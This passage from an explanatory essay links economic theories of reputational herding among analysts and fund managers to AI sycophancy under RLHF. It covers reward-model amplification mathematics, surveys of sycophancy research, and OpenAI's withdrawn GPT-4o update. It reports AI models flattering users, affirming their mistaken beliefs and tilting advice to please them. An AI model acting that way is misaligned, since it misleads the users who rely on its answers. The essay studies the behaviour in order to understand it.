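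Evaluators may have mistaken accuracy for honesty, and Meloso and colleagues show that a learning model with this error fits the estimates. At the 80% prior, a reporter who says "blue" every time is right in four rounds out of five and can easily seem honest. The mistake also reduced the gain from lying. If evaluators had judged reporters' behaviour correctly, lying at the 80% prior would have gained about 22 points instead of 10.

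### Computers as evaluators

Meloso and colleagues then replaced the human evaluators with computer programs. For 47 new reporters, the program treated every report as honest. Honesty rose to about 66% at the 60% prior and hardly changed at the 80% prior. For another 48 reporters, the program started with no assumption about how honest reporters were and learned from experience. These reporters were no more honest than those with human evaluators.

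Trust explains much of the difference between the two programs. At the 60% prior, a reporter benefits from honesty only if the evaluator thinks reporters choose the honest plan more than 57% of the time. Reporters paired with human evaluators chose it 49% of the time, so an evaluator who knew this would have given them a slight reason to lie. The learning program was paired with a similar mixture of honest and dishonest reporters, and its trust in them stayed low.

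But reputation doesn't explain all the lying. A reporter with an orange shell at the 60% prior could expect an estimate of 44% from the trusting program after telling the truth and 22% after lying, yet about a third of choices were for the dishonest plan. These participants may have misunderstood the game. The experiment had only one reporter at a time, so it tested whether people lean toward the expected answer, not whether they copy one another.

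### Fund managers and the risk of dismissal

Evidence on copying comes mostly from finance, where researchers can follow people's careers. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, tracked 453 managers of American share funds who were in charge at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. A manager counted as "terminated" after losing the fund and then either disappearing from the industry's records or running less money elsewhere. This happened in about 15.5% of cases a year, though some managers may have left by choice.

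Poor results raised the risk of termination more for younger managers, as Holmström's theory of career concerns predicts. Trailing the market by an extra ten percentage points raised the chance of termination by about 7 points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by about 14 points for a manager ten years younger.

Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether being unusual also made managers more likely to lose their jobs, after allowing for their returns. They measured how far each fund differed from the average for similar funds in its mix of industries and in its own risk, meaning swings in its returns that the market as a whole doesn't explain. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in each of these differences added to the chance of termination.

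| What was unusual | Age 35, trailed the market | Age 35, beat it | Age 45, trailed the market | Age 45, beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of industries | +4.5 | +2.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 |
| Level of risk | +5.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | −2.2 |

Only the 4.5, 5.5 and 2.7 figures are statistically significant. They fit the idea of sharing the blame, since a manager who loses money in an unusual way is in more danger than one who loses it the way everyone else does. Younger managers also behaved more conventionally. Those ten years younger than average were 11% closer to the typical industry mix and 12% closer to the typical level of risk.

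A company might also dismiss an unconventional manager because people who buy a growth fund expect a certain style of investing and may object if they get something else. Jeff Vinik's Magellan fund at Fidelity beat 80% of growth funds in 1995, but the press criticised his heavy bet on technology shares. In 1996 he moved into cash and bonds, trailed the market and left. The *New York Times* concluded that the trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it".

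Young managers also had a reason to avoid risk that was separate from any wish to resemble their colleagues. For managers under 45, each percentage point below the market raised the chance of termination by about 1.7 percentage points, while each point above it lowered the chance by only about 0.3. A bet that was equally likely to beat the market by five points or trail it by five would therefore have raised a young manager's chance of termination by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Managers could avoid such bets by holding roughly what the market held.

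### Analysts and newsletters

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced stock analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose their jobs over forecasts far from the consensus (the average of other analysts' forecasts), even after controlling for accuracy. According to Chevalier and Ellison, an earlier version of the paper found that younger analysts stayed closer to the consensus and tended to publish after their older colleagues.

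Later data suggest that after 2003 analysts became less likely to lose their jobs over bold or inaccurate forecasts. Fund companies, however, became stricter with experienced managers, and inexperienced managers no longer take less risk than experienced ones, as they did in the 1990s. This change supports the idea that managers respond to the threat of dismissal.

An analyst's employer may also want something other than accuracy. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that analysts who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers than equally accurate colleagues. Accuracy mattered less to an analyst's career, and optimism more, when the analyst covered a company whose shares the analyst's firm had helped to sell. Such an analyst is closer to Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser than to an expert who wants to look competent. Analysts who all publish optimistic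 forecasts may be pleasing their employers rather than copying one another.

*Herding among Investment Newsletters* (Graham, 1999) compared the recommendations of investment newsletters with those of Value Line, a well-known investment adviser. A newsletter was more likely to follow Value Line if its analyst had a high reputation or low ability. This can be reconciled with the studies in which inexperienced people were the most cautious, because experience and reputation are different. A young manager can easily lose a job despite having little reputation to lose, while a famous newsletter writer may have a reputation to protect even when safe from dismissal.

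Graham also found more herding when the analysts' signals were correlated, as Scharfstein and Stein's theory predicts. But analysts with correlated signals would often agree even if they never read one another's work, so this result alone is weak evidence of copying. Other research has found little or no sign that newsletter analysts follow one another.

### Economists who stand out

Economic forecasters seem to make bolder forecasts as they age. Lamont (2002), in *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, studied the forecasts that *Business Week* collected from economists at the end of each year. As forecasters aged and became more established, their forecasts moved further from everyone else's and became less accurate. The University of Chicago Magazine quotes Lamont, who once worked for a forecasting firm, as saying that what forecasters "get paid for is their reputation".

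Lamont's older economists made bolder forecasts but were less accurate, which looks more like exaggeration than greater knowledge. If they had been bolder because they knew more, their bold forecasts should have been better than average. They may have exaggerated because established forecasters have less to lose from being wrong or more to gain from attention.

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) reports results from another survey that contradict Lamont's finding on age, and suggests that a difference between the surveys could explain both results. The second survey does not reveal who made each forecast, which should weaken any wish to impress the public.

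Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, tested again whether economists' forecasts become more extreme with age. They used the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel, whose members' names and employers appear beside their forecasts. The forecasts were made between 1982 and 2002 and covered two American interest rates and the dollar-yen exchange rate. Mitchell and Pearce did not find this pattern, even though the forecasts were public.

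Mitchell and Pearce found signs that independent forecasters made more extreme predictions than economists at banks and securities firms. This supports the theory that forecasters compete partly for publicity, since an independent forecaster can gain clients from press coverage more directly than a bank's economist can. They describe similar findings in three other surveys, including Lamont's, in which economists who owned their firms made more extreme forecasts. The effect of a forecaster's employer therefore has better support than the effect of age. However, people with unusual views may be more likely to work for themselves.

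Most of the panel's economists also forecast less accurately than a rule that assumes today's rate will not change. Their wide disagreements therefore probably reflect little private knowledge of future rates.

### Agreement without copying

Two analysts who attend the same company presentation will probably publish similar forecasts, even if neither sees the other's. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, call this clustering and reserve "herding" for similarity that comes from people influencing one another. Researchers see the forecasts but usually not the evidence behind them, so they can't easily tell clustering from herding.

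Even when people do influence one another, reputation need not be the reason. Suppose the consensus is that a company will earn $1.00 a share, and a newcomer and a veteran both have private evidence that points to $1.20. If the newcomer's evidence should get a quarter of the weight and the veteran's half, their honest forecasts are $1.05 and $1.10. The newcomer stays closer to the consensus only because the newcomer's evidence is weaker. The finding that young analysts and fund managers are more conventional could therefore be true even if none of them cared about their careers.

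Employers may have good reason to dismiss analysts for bold forecasts, because poor forecasters tend to get more extreme readings. A penalty for boldness also doesn't show that analysts hide what they know to avoid it.

The order in which forecasts appear is just as hard to interpret. *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk* (Smirnov and Starkov, 2026) shows that early forecasts can be more informative than later ones even when nobody is copying. Several studies have found this pattern in analysts' earnings forecasts, and researchers often take it as a sign that the later analysts are copying. The paper's model has only one analyst. Good analysts find things out over time and report them promptly to earn more credit, while those who know nothing spread their guesses out, so late forecasts contain a larger share of guesses.

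### Checking forecasts against results

Forecast errors can help separate honest agreement from distortion. Suppose that honest forecasts like the veteran's $1.10 are typically off by 10 cents. If the veteran publishes $1.10, the forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low. A cautious forecast of $1.05 will be too low about 69% of the time, and an exaggerated forecast of $1.15 will be too high about 69% of the time. A researcher can therefore count how many of the forecasts published above the consensus turned out to be too high.

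It is best to do the same for forecasts below the consensus and compare the two groups. A sudden recession makes nearly all forecasts too high, including those below the consensus, so the comparison removes much of the recession's effect. Shared information doesn't invalidate the test either, because the honest forecast already takes it into account.

*Who Herds?* (2006), by Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati, found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Forecasts above the consensus tended to be too high, and those below it too low. This is strong evidence against the view that analysts mostly hide their disagreements, but it doesn't show why they exaggerate. They could be trying to stand out, or they could honestly overestimate how good their information is.

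Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, sorted analysts' earnings forecasts into bold ones and herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate before, had more experience, worked for a large broker or followed few industries. Bold forecasts were also more accurate, unlike those of Lamont's older economists. By itself, this could just mean that better-informed analysts make bold forecasts more often.

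But Clement and Tse also looked at how analysts revised their forecasts. If an analyst uses all the available evidence, the revision should not predict the forecast's error. Errors were more closely related to revisions when analysts herded, which suggests that those analysts had left out some of what they knew. This need not contradict *Who Herds?*, because analysts could exaggerate on average while some stay too close to the consensus. Neither result identifies the motive, since an analyst may also give new evidence too little weight by mistake.

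Jiang and Verardo (2018), in *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill?*, found that funds that tended to follow other institutions' trades earned over 2% a year less than funds that tended to go against them. The funds that went against other institutions also anticipated their later trades. The difference in returns was larger among managers with stronger career concerns, as we would expect if less able managers copy to protect their jobs and more able ones stand out to prove themselves. Less able managers might also copy because they have few ideas of their own, but that wouldn't explain why career concerns make a difference.

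Another approach is to study how analysts respond when their incentives change during the year. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, treat analysts as competitors for "All-Star" status and for rewards within their firms. In data from 1991 to 2007, analysts who were behind partway through the year were more likely than the leaders to make their forecasts bolder afterwards. The effect was stronger when less time remained, which is hard to explain by shared information alone. It was also stronger among inexperienced analysts, whom Hong and colleagues found were the most likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts. Inexperienced analysts may therefore avoid bold forecasts while they are doing well but risk them after falling behind.

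## Whether an AI system trained on approval is in the expert's position

Researchers who study stock analysts have to work out from careers and bonuses what the profession rewards. The developer of an AI model chooses the reward, so the case against training on human approval is easier to state. It has four steps:

1. People judge answers partly by whether they agree with them.
2. Developers turn those judgements into the reward they use in training.
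3. Training on that reward makes a model agree with people more than the evidence warrants.
4. Nothing else in the model's training or use corrects this.

Without the last step, the argument shows only that there is a pressure toward agreement, which a developer might offset.

RLHF is designed to reward a model according to people's judgements of its answers. But the person who rates an answer may not be the person who asked the question. A paid rater has little stake in a stranger's opinion of a tax, for example, so agreeing with the stranger earns the model a reward only if the rater shares that opinion or prefers answers that agree with users.

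Early results are mixed on whether people reward agreement. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that users rated an assistant told to put accuracy first lower on respect and satisfaction, but did not prefer an extra-sycophantic assistant to an ordinary one. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) did not prefer greater sycophancy either.

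To find out whether training on approval makes a model agree more, researchers have to compare the model before and after that stage. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 researchers who had written about sycophancy or related subjects, and 89% agreed that learning from human preferences is its main cause. That view is hard to reconcile with the three models that Yang and colleagues followed, in which most of the sycophancy was present before the approval stage.

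### What counts as sycophancy

Ye and colleagues also reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted the behaviours these papers describe into kinds. The table gives an example of each kind and the number of papers that covered it. Some papers covered several kinds.

| What the model responds to | Openly | Indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| The user's factual claims | Gives up a right answer for the user's wrong one (44) | Carries on without correcting a mistaken premise (11) |
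| The user's opinions | Adopts the user's moral or political view (30) | Leaves out evidence for the other side (16) |
| The user's abilities or character | Gives unearned praise (12) | Quietly lowers its standards (1) |
| The user's feelings | Endorses an emotional reaction whether or not it is justified (11) | Avoids feedback that might upset the user (5) |

The theories of reputation are about the top half of the table. An adviser can look well informed by agreeing with a client about the economy, but not by telling the client how clever they are. A better explanation for unearned praise is that people simply enjoy it. Agreement and praise also seem to be separate inside AI models, since Ye and colleagues cite work in which researchers could turn each up or down independently. A study of one is therefore weak evidence about the other. One benchmark, which tests whether models abandon factual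 answers, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covered, while another, on personal advice, ranked it as the least.

The researchers in the survey rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Switching from a right answer to a wrong one after the user objects scored highest, at 2.1. Unwarranted praise scored 1.7. Deferential language scored only 0.2, so most of these researchers would not call a model sycophantic just for being polite. Their average ratings were stable, but individuals disagreed a great deal about what counts as sycophantic.

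Sycophancy is fairly easy to distinguish from politeness, because a model can be courteous and still tell users they are wrong. It is harder to distinguish from a reasonable change of mind, because a user's opinion is often evidence. Ye and colleagues describe a definition by Atwell and colleagues that separates the two. Under this definition, a model is sycophantic to the extent that it moves further toward the user's view than Bayes' rule justifies.

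Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model's own evidence makes A 80% likely. The user says B. If users like this one are right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the odds on A should fall from 4 to

$$4\times\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx2.7$$

which is a probability of about 73%. The model should sound a little less sure but still answer A. If the user is a specialist who is right 90% of the time, the probability of A falls to 31% and the model should switch. A user who merely repeats the same opinion more firmly has added little or no evidence, and the model should hardly move.

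The weakness of this definition is that someone has to decide how reliable the user is. But it suggests a test, since a model that updates reasonably would respond more to experts than to other people. Ye and colleagues summarise an experiment on seven families of models in which the user's opinion, not their expertise, was the main trigger for agreement.

Adapting to a user isn't always sycophantic either. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) describe a common test in which researchers tell a model something about the user, such as that they are a doctoral student in computer science, and look for changes in its answers. Giving that student a more technical explanation would be good service, but changing the answer to a factual question would not. Batzner and colleagues also object to the word "sycophancy" because it implies that the flatterer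 seeks personal gain. They suggest "agreeableness bias" for studies that don't ask people how the answers come across. Ye and colleagues keep the word but apply it to patterns in a model's answers, whatever their cause.

### Readers, bosses and raters

The reward for an AI model's answer depends on what the rater can check, as it does for human experts.

| Human adviser | Closest AI case | What earns the reward |
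|---|---|---|
| Analyst whose forecast the client checks against results | Model whose program has to pass a test | The answer most likely to be right |
| Newspaper whose readers never learn the truth | Model whose rater can't check the answer | What raters already believe |
| Worker who has heard what the boss thinks | Model whose user states an opinion in the prompt | That user's opinion, if raters favour agreement |
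| Manager who decides after another manager | AI agent that sees another agent's answer first | Possibly the other agent's answer |
| Policy analyst who fears looking disloyal | Model whose raters take some conclusions as a sign of bias | Avoiding those conclusions, even when they are correct |

The newspaper's problem can arise even if raters don't enjoy being agreed with. Suppose raters see a hundred claims and think each is 70% likely to be true. For each claim, they compare an answer that affirms it with one that denies it and try to choose the accurate one. They will choose the affirming answer every time, so the reward favours affirming all hundred claims, even though about 30 are false if the raters' beliefs are well founded.

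An AI system trained on the approval of a rater who takes each answer at face value distorts its answers more than the editor in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of a newspaper. An ordinary editor with the same 70% prior suppresses only 21% of unexpected findings, because readers allow for the editor's temptation to print what they expect. The rater makes no such allowance, and so doesn't limit the distortion.

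The hint about what the boss believes is also stronger in the AI case. Prendergast's warehouse worker had only a remark from a meeting and gave it half the weight, whereas a user who writes "I think it's 80" states the belief outright. When the hint is perfectly accurate, the worker's formula gives the study no weight, so reporting 80 earns the largest bonus whatever the study found. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a finding that a simple statement of this kind led models to agree with wrong beliefs 64% of the time on average, with a range of 47% to 95% across seven model families. The finding shows that models respond to such hints, but not that they learned to do so from approval.

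*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* applies the theory of reputation to chatbots. One of two chatbots has the data it needs to answer a question, and the other is guessing. A rater tries to pick the informed one, and a chatbot is rewarded only if the rater picks it. Suppose the right answer is equally likely to be any number between −1 and 1, and the rater has an estimate of it that is off by up to 0.5. The rater can rule out any answer more than 0.5 away from that estimate. A guess of 0 passes this check half the time, but a guess of 1 passes only a quarter of the time. If the rater picks at random when both answers pass, the guessing chatbot does best by answering 0. The paper presents this as a form of sycophancy.

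The rater can remove the incentive by favoring the more extreme of two plausible answers, in this example up to 83% of the time. Safe guesses then have no advantage, the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth, and the rater picks it 79% of the time. An individual rater neither gains nor loses by favoring the more extreme answer, because in this equilibrium two answers that both survive the check are equally credible. We therefore can't assume that real raters do it. If they toss a coin, or if the reward depends only on how credible each answer seems, safe guesses regain their advantage. The guessing chatbot also makes safer guesses when the rater already trusts it more than the other chatbot.

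### Where the comparison strains

An AI system trained on approval can behave like the human experts in these models without thinking, as they do, about how it will look. If agreeable answers get higher scores, training makes such answers more common, even if nothing in the system represents a rater, a career or a reputation. The theory can then still predict the behaviour without assuming that the system wants approval.

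It matters which of these is going on, because a model that reasoned about its incentives would change its answers as soon as someone described new ones. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tried this with eight language models. They gave each one the role of Crawford and Sobel's biased adviser, told it the true value and explained its payoff. With a bias of 0.12, a strategic adviser can credibly say only whether the value is above or below 0.26. The models instead tended to state the true value plus 0.12. On a scale where full disclosure scores 1, their messages scored about 0.82, compared with 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. (The average leaves out one model that often broke the required format.)

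The models behaved almost the same whether the researchers told them to maximise their own payoff or to be honest. Some of them could have played the strategic game, though. When told how many intervals to use, the models built for step-by-step reasoning named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. So describing an incentive to a model doesn't make it act as economists expect a person to. The experiment didn't test what would happen if a developer trained a model on that payoff, which is the case that matters for RLHF.

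Human experts also usually own their reputations, whereas an AI model's reputation belongs mostly to its developer, who answers to journalists, researchers and business customers as well as to raters. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after acknowledging that the answers had become too flattering. OpenAI and Anthropic now tell their models in published guidelines not to be sycophantic. One user can check few of a model's answers, but outsiders can test the model on thousands of questions with known answers and publish the score, much as a rival newspaper can expose a false story.

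Punishment by outsiders is the most obvious way the pressure toward sycophancy could be corrected, but outsiders can punish only what they detect. Ye and colleagues find that neither company's guidelines clearly address indirect sycophancy, such as leaving out the other side's evidence. A developer who worked only on the forms that benchmarks measure could produce a model that never openly gives in to users but still gives them only the evidence for one side. Developers also want people to keep using their products, which may encourage sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann report that leading models are not becoming more sycophantic over time.

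### Pleasing the user and informing the user

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI with no reputational motive. The AI has more information than the user, and its objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to be true. It is closer to Mullainathan and Shleifer's newspaper, which slants its stories to please readers, than to an expert who wants to look competent. However, the newspaper slants toward its readers' existing beliefs rather than their hopes, because they dislike being contradicted.

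The tilt misleads people who don't know about it and leaves those who correct for it with a less precise estimate. As a simplified example, suppose a supporter of a tax cut asks an AI how much the cut will add to growth. Words are imprecise, so even after a straight answer the supporter's impression is typically off by half a percentage point. A tilted answer might instead convey one point plus half of the true effect. If the tax cut will do nothing, a naive supporter comes away believing that it will add a point. A supporter who knows about the tilt can subtract the one point and double what is left, which gives the right answer on average but also doubles the typical error, from half a point to a full point.

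Egorov and Sonin reach the same two conclusions in general. Sophisticated users filter out the predictable part of the tilt but still learn less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake it for information, so their political preferences distort their factual beliefs. Greater sophistication can help users interpret the advice but also make the advice itself worse.

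People who already know a lot about a subject get more informative and less slanted advice, so those who know least get the worst advice. Contrary to the usual worry about echo chambers, the theoretical model also implies that the distortion matters most when what users want to be true differs from what they expect. A supporter who hopes a tax cut will work but suspects it won't is at greater risk than one who is already convinced. Researchers could test this by asking an AI system the same question while separately varying the user's stated hopes and stated expectations. Egorov and Sonin show that this can reveal how strongly the system's answers depend on the facts, even though nobody can vary the real effect of a tax cut.

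The harm from the tilt depends on how many users are sophisticated. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people may learn to decode sycophantic language, as readers of job references learn to discount praise. But people may notice sycophancy and still trust the adviser. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants judged AI advisers both more sycophantic and more trustworthy than human ones.

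### When the reward depends on the truth

*The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) also studies an adviser shaped by rewards, with much more encouraging results. The paper replaces Crawford and Sobel's adviser with a simple learning program. The program observes the true value, sends a message and receives a payoff that depends on how close the listener's decision is to the adviser's preferred decision. It keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each message at each value, and sends the messages with higher estimates more often. The listener always knows how the program currently chooses messages and makes the best decision given the message.

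Suppose the two sides want the same thing, but the program starts by sending messages at random. The listener ignores them and always chooses 0.5. When the true value is 0.2, the loss is 0.3 squared, or 0.09. If the program happens to use one message slightly more often at 0.2, the listener will respond to that message by choosing a slightly lower number, perhaps 0.48. The loss falls to about 0.078, so the program uses the message at 0.2 even more often, and the message gradually acquires a meaning.

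With 21 possible values, the program always ended up delivering at least 98% of the benefit of perfect communication. It never reached 100% because it kept experimenting. The listener had to allow for the chance that any message was an experiment, and so responded too cautiously.

When the advising program's preferred decisions are higher than the listener's, the meanings of its messages never stabilize. It sends one message for all the high values, but for lower values it keeps switching to the message used for the next value up, and the listener keeps adjusting. In the simulations, both still did better than in the best equilibrium under Crawford and Sobel's theory.

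Learning from rewards therefore needn't produce empty or flattering advice. But the program's payoff always depends on the truth, and a rater who can't check an answer can't base the reward on whether it is true. If the program were rewarded for matching the listener's existing opinion, the same learning process would teach it to repeat that opinion whatever the true value was. Calvano and colleagues also make the generous assumption that the listener knows the program's habits, though few users know how a developer has just changed a chatbot. They acknowledge that their program is far simpler than the systems people use.

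Developers can train the same model on some tasks with checkable answers and on others that only raters' opinions can score. If the reward shapes the model's behavior, the model should be more reliable on the checkable tasks and more agreeable on the rest. Figures that Anthropic published in 2026, which Ye and colleagues cite, fit this pattern. In about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its Claude models for personal guidance, the rate of sycophancy was 9% overall but 25% in those about relationships, where there is rarely an answer to check. The difference could have other causes, though. People who ask about a quarrel usually tell only their own side, and a model that accepts their account may look sycophantic without having learned to please anyone.

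## How training on approval can increase agreement

Raters' slight preference for answers that agree with them can become a strong tendency to agree in the model they help train. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual three-stage procedure. A developer takes a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer uses their choices to fit a reward model, a program that predicts which answer people will prefer. Finally, the developer adjusts the AI model so that its answers score higher with the reward model, with a penalty for changing it too much from how it was at the start of this stage.

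### From a 55% preference to 88% agreement

The reward model gives each answer a score, $r$. Developers usually connect these scores to raters' choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(\text{rater prefers } a \text{ to } b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}$$

Two answers with the same score each have a 50% chance of winning, and only the difference between scores matters. Suppose a user has a mistaken belief, and raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. The reward model fits these choices if

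$$r_{\text{agree}}-r_{\text{correct}}=\ln\frac{0.55}{0.45}\approx0.20$$

In the last stage, the developer looks for the mix of answers that maximises

$$\text{average reward}-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new mix of answers is from the original one, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If the original model agrees with the mistake half the time and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the totals are as follows:

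| Share of answers that agree | Extra reward | Penalty | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.0401 | 0.0082 | 0.0319 |
| 88% | 0.0763 | 0.0326 | 0.0437 |
| 100% | 0.1003 | 0.0693 | 0.0310 |

The best mix is about 88% agreement. In general, training that reaches its optimum multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here the odds of agreement rise from 1 to $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4.

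If $\lambda$ were 1, the model would agree 55% of the time, just as often as raters prefer agreement. At $\lambda = 0.05$, it would agree 98% of the time. The raters' preference is amplified because the developer trains the model to seek the highest reward rather than to match how often they prefer agreement.

Hiring more raters would average out random mistakes, but if raters share a lean toward agreement, more comparisons would only measure the 55% more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about raters under stress. They suspect that stress may shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, but they haven't tested this.

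The effect depends on how often the model agreed with the mistake before training. If it did so 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to only 7%. If raters instead preferred the correction 55% of the time, training would cut agreement from 50% to 12%.

### When agreement earns more reward

Shapira and colleagues derive a condition that covers all these cases. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's mistake and 0 if it doesn't. The ideal result of training changes the share of agreeing answers by

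$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\!\left(A,\;e^{r/\lambda}\right)}{\mathrm{E}\!\left[e^{r/\lambda}\right]}$$

where the covariance and the average are over the original model's answers. So agreement increases if it tends to go with a high value of $e^{r/\lambda}$. When the penalty is heavy and the model can move only a little, this reduces to a comparison of averages, and agreement increases if agreeing answers have the higher average reward.

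When the penalty is light, a few answers with very high scores can matter more than the average score. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1. Nine corrections in ten are blunt and score 0, but the tenth is tactful and scores 2. Corrections therefore average 0.2, and training with a penalty weight of 1 raises agreement from 50% to 62%. With a weight of 0.1, agreement falls below 0.1% because nearly every answer becomes a tactful correction.

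Therefore, training harder on approval doesn't always make a model agree with users more. But it can do so even when agreeing answers don't score higher on average, if a few of them get the highest scores.

### What reward models prefer

The mathematics does not show whether real rewards favour agreement. Ethan Perez and colleagues tested models with questions written by AI models and found that larger models tended to be more sycophantic (*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, 2022). This is weak evidence about the effect of training on approval, since large models differ from small ones in many other ways.

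In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in several commercial assistants and then analysed existing data on which answers human raters preferred. Shapira and colleagues report that the raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma's team controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

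Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models learn to favor agreement with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken hint, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In other prompts, the user challenged an answer the model had already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from a model instructed to be accurate. They scored the answers with three publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

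On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The figure was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Tone may explain some of the gap, because answers written to support the user may also sound more encouraging or confident. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models, which may behave differently.

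They then tested whether these gaps predict what happens when a system selects for reward. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, without retraining the model. If agreeing answers always scored slightly higher and made up half of all answers, keeping the best of four would produce agreement 94% of the time. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others.

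This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show that approval training makes models more sycophantic overall. Suppose agreement gets the higher reward on 35% of prompts and correction gets it on the other 65%, with every gap as large as in the 55% example. Training would raise agreement from 50% to 88% on the first group and lower it from 50% to 12% on the second, so the overall rate would fall to about 39%. Whether sycophancy rises overall depends on the sizes of the gaps and how often the model agreed before training.

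Shapira and colleagues also compared a publicly available model based on Meta's Llama 3 with a version trained with RLHF. The RLHF version was more sycophantic, but this is only one pair of models.

Shapira and colleagues offer two reasons why raters might favour agreement. Raters may find a supportive answer kinder even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may share the belief and think the answer is right. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They do not test this conjecture.

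### The GPT-4o update

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are rating answers to their own prompts. These ratings contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's fullest explanation is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

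OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, including measures of whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed the model's use of memory and its training data, and each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

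An invented example shows how changing the balance between rewards could have this effect. Suppose the main reward favours correcting a user by 0.3, while user ratings favour agreeing by 0.5. The original model agrees half the time, and the penalty weight is again 0.1. If user ratings make up 20% of the total reward, agreement falls to about 20%. If they make up half, agreement rises to 73%, even though the ratings are no more biased than before.

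OpenAI also explained why its checks failed. The update did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to release the update because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. Learning to please users at the expense of good advice could therefore improve a model's results in such a trial. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

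The episode supports the view that training on approval can increase sycophancy in a commercial model, and that other rewards can restrain it. It is weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish a comparison without the ratings. The behaviour users noticed was also mostly flattery and emotional validation, which may have different causes from agreement with factual mistakes.

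### Agreement before approval training

A model might also learn to agree by imitating people. It is first trained to predict human writing, in which people often go along with what someone has just said. Developers then train it on examples of helpful answers, which may teach it to accept the user's assumptions. If these stages explain most sycophancy, a model should be nearly as sycophantic before raters compare its answers as afterwards.

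Yang and colleagues found this pattern in the three models they followed. Their result would fit a model that agreed with users' mistakes 46% of the time just before the approval stage and 50% just after. In the worked example, raters who preferred agreement only 50.4% of the time would be enough to produce that rise. Larger effects in opposite directions could also cancel out, since reward models favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others.

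This does not contradict the theory of Shapira and colleagues, in which approval training changes how often a model gives answers it could already give. The model could learn to give agreeable answers by imitation, and approval training could then make those answers more or less common.

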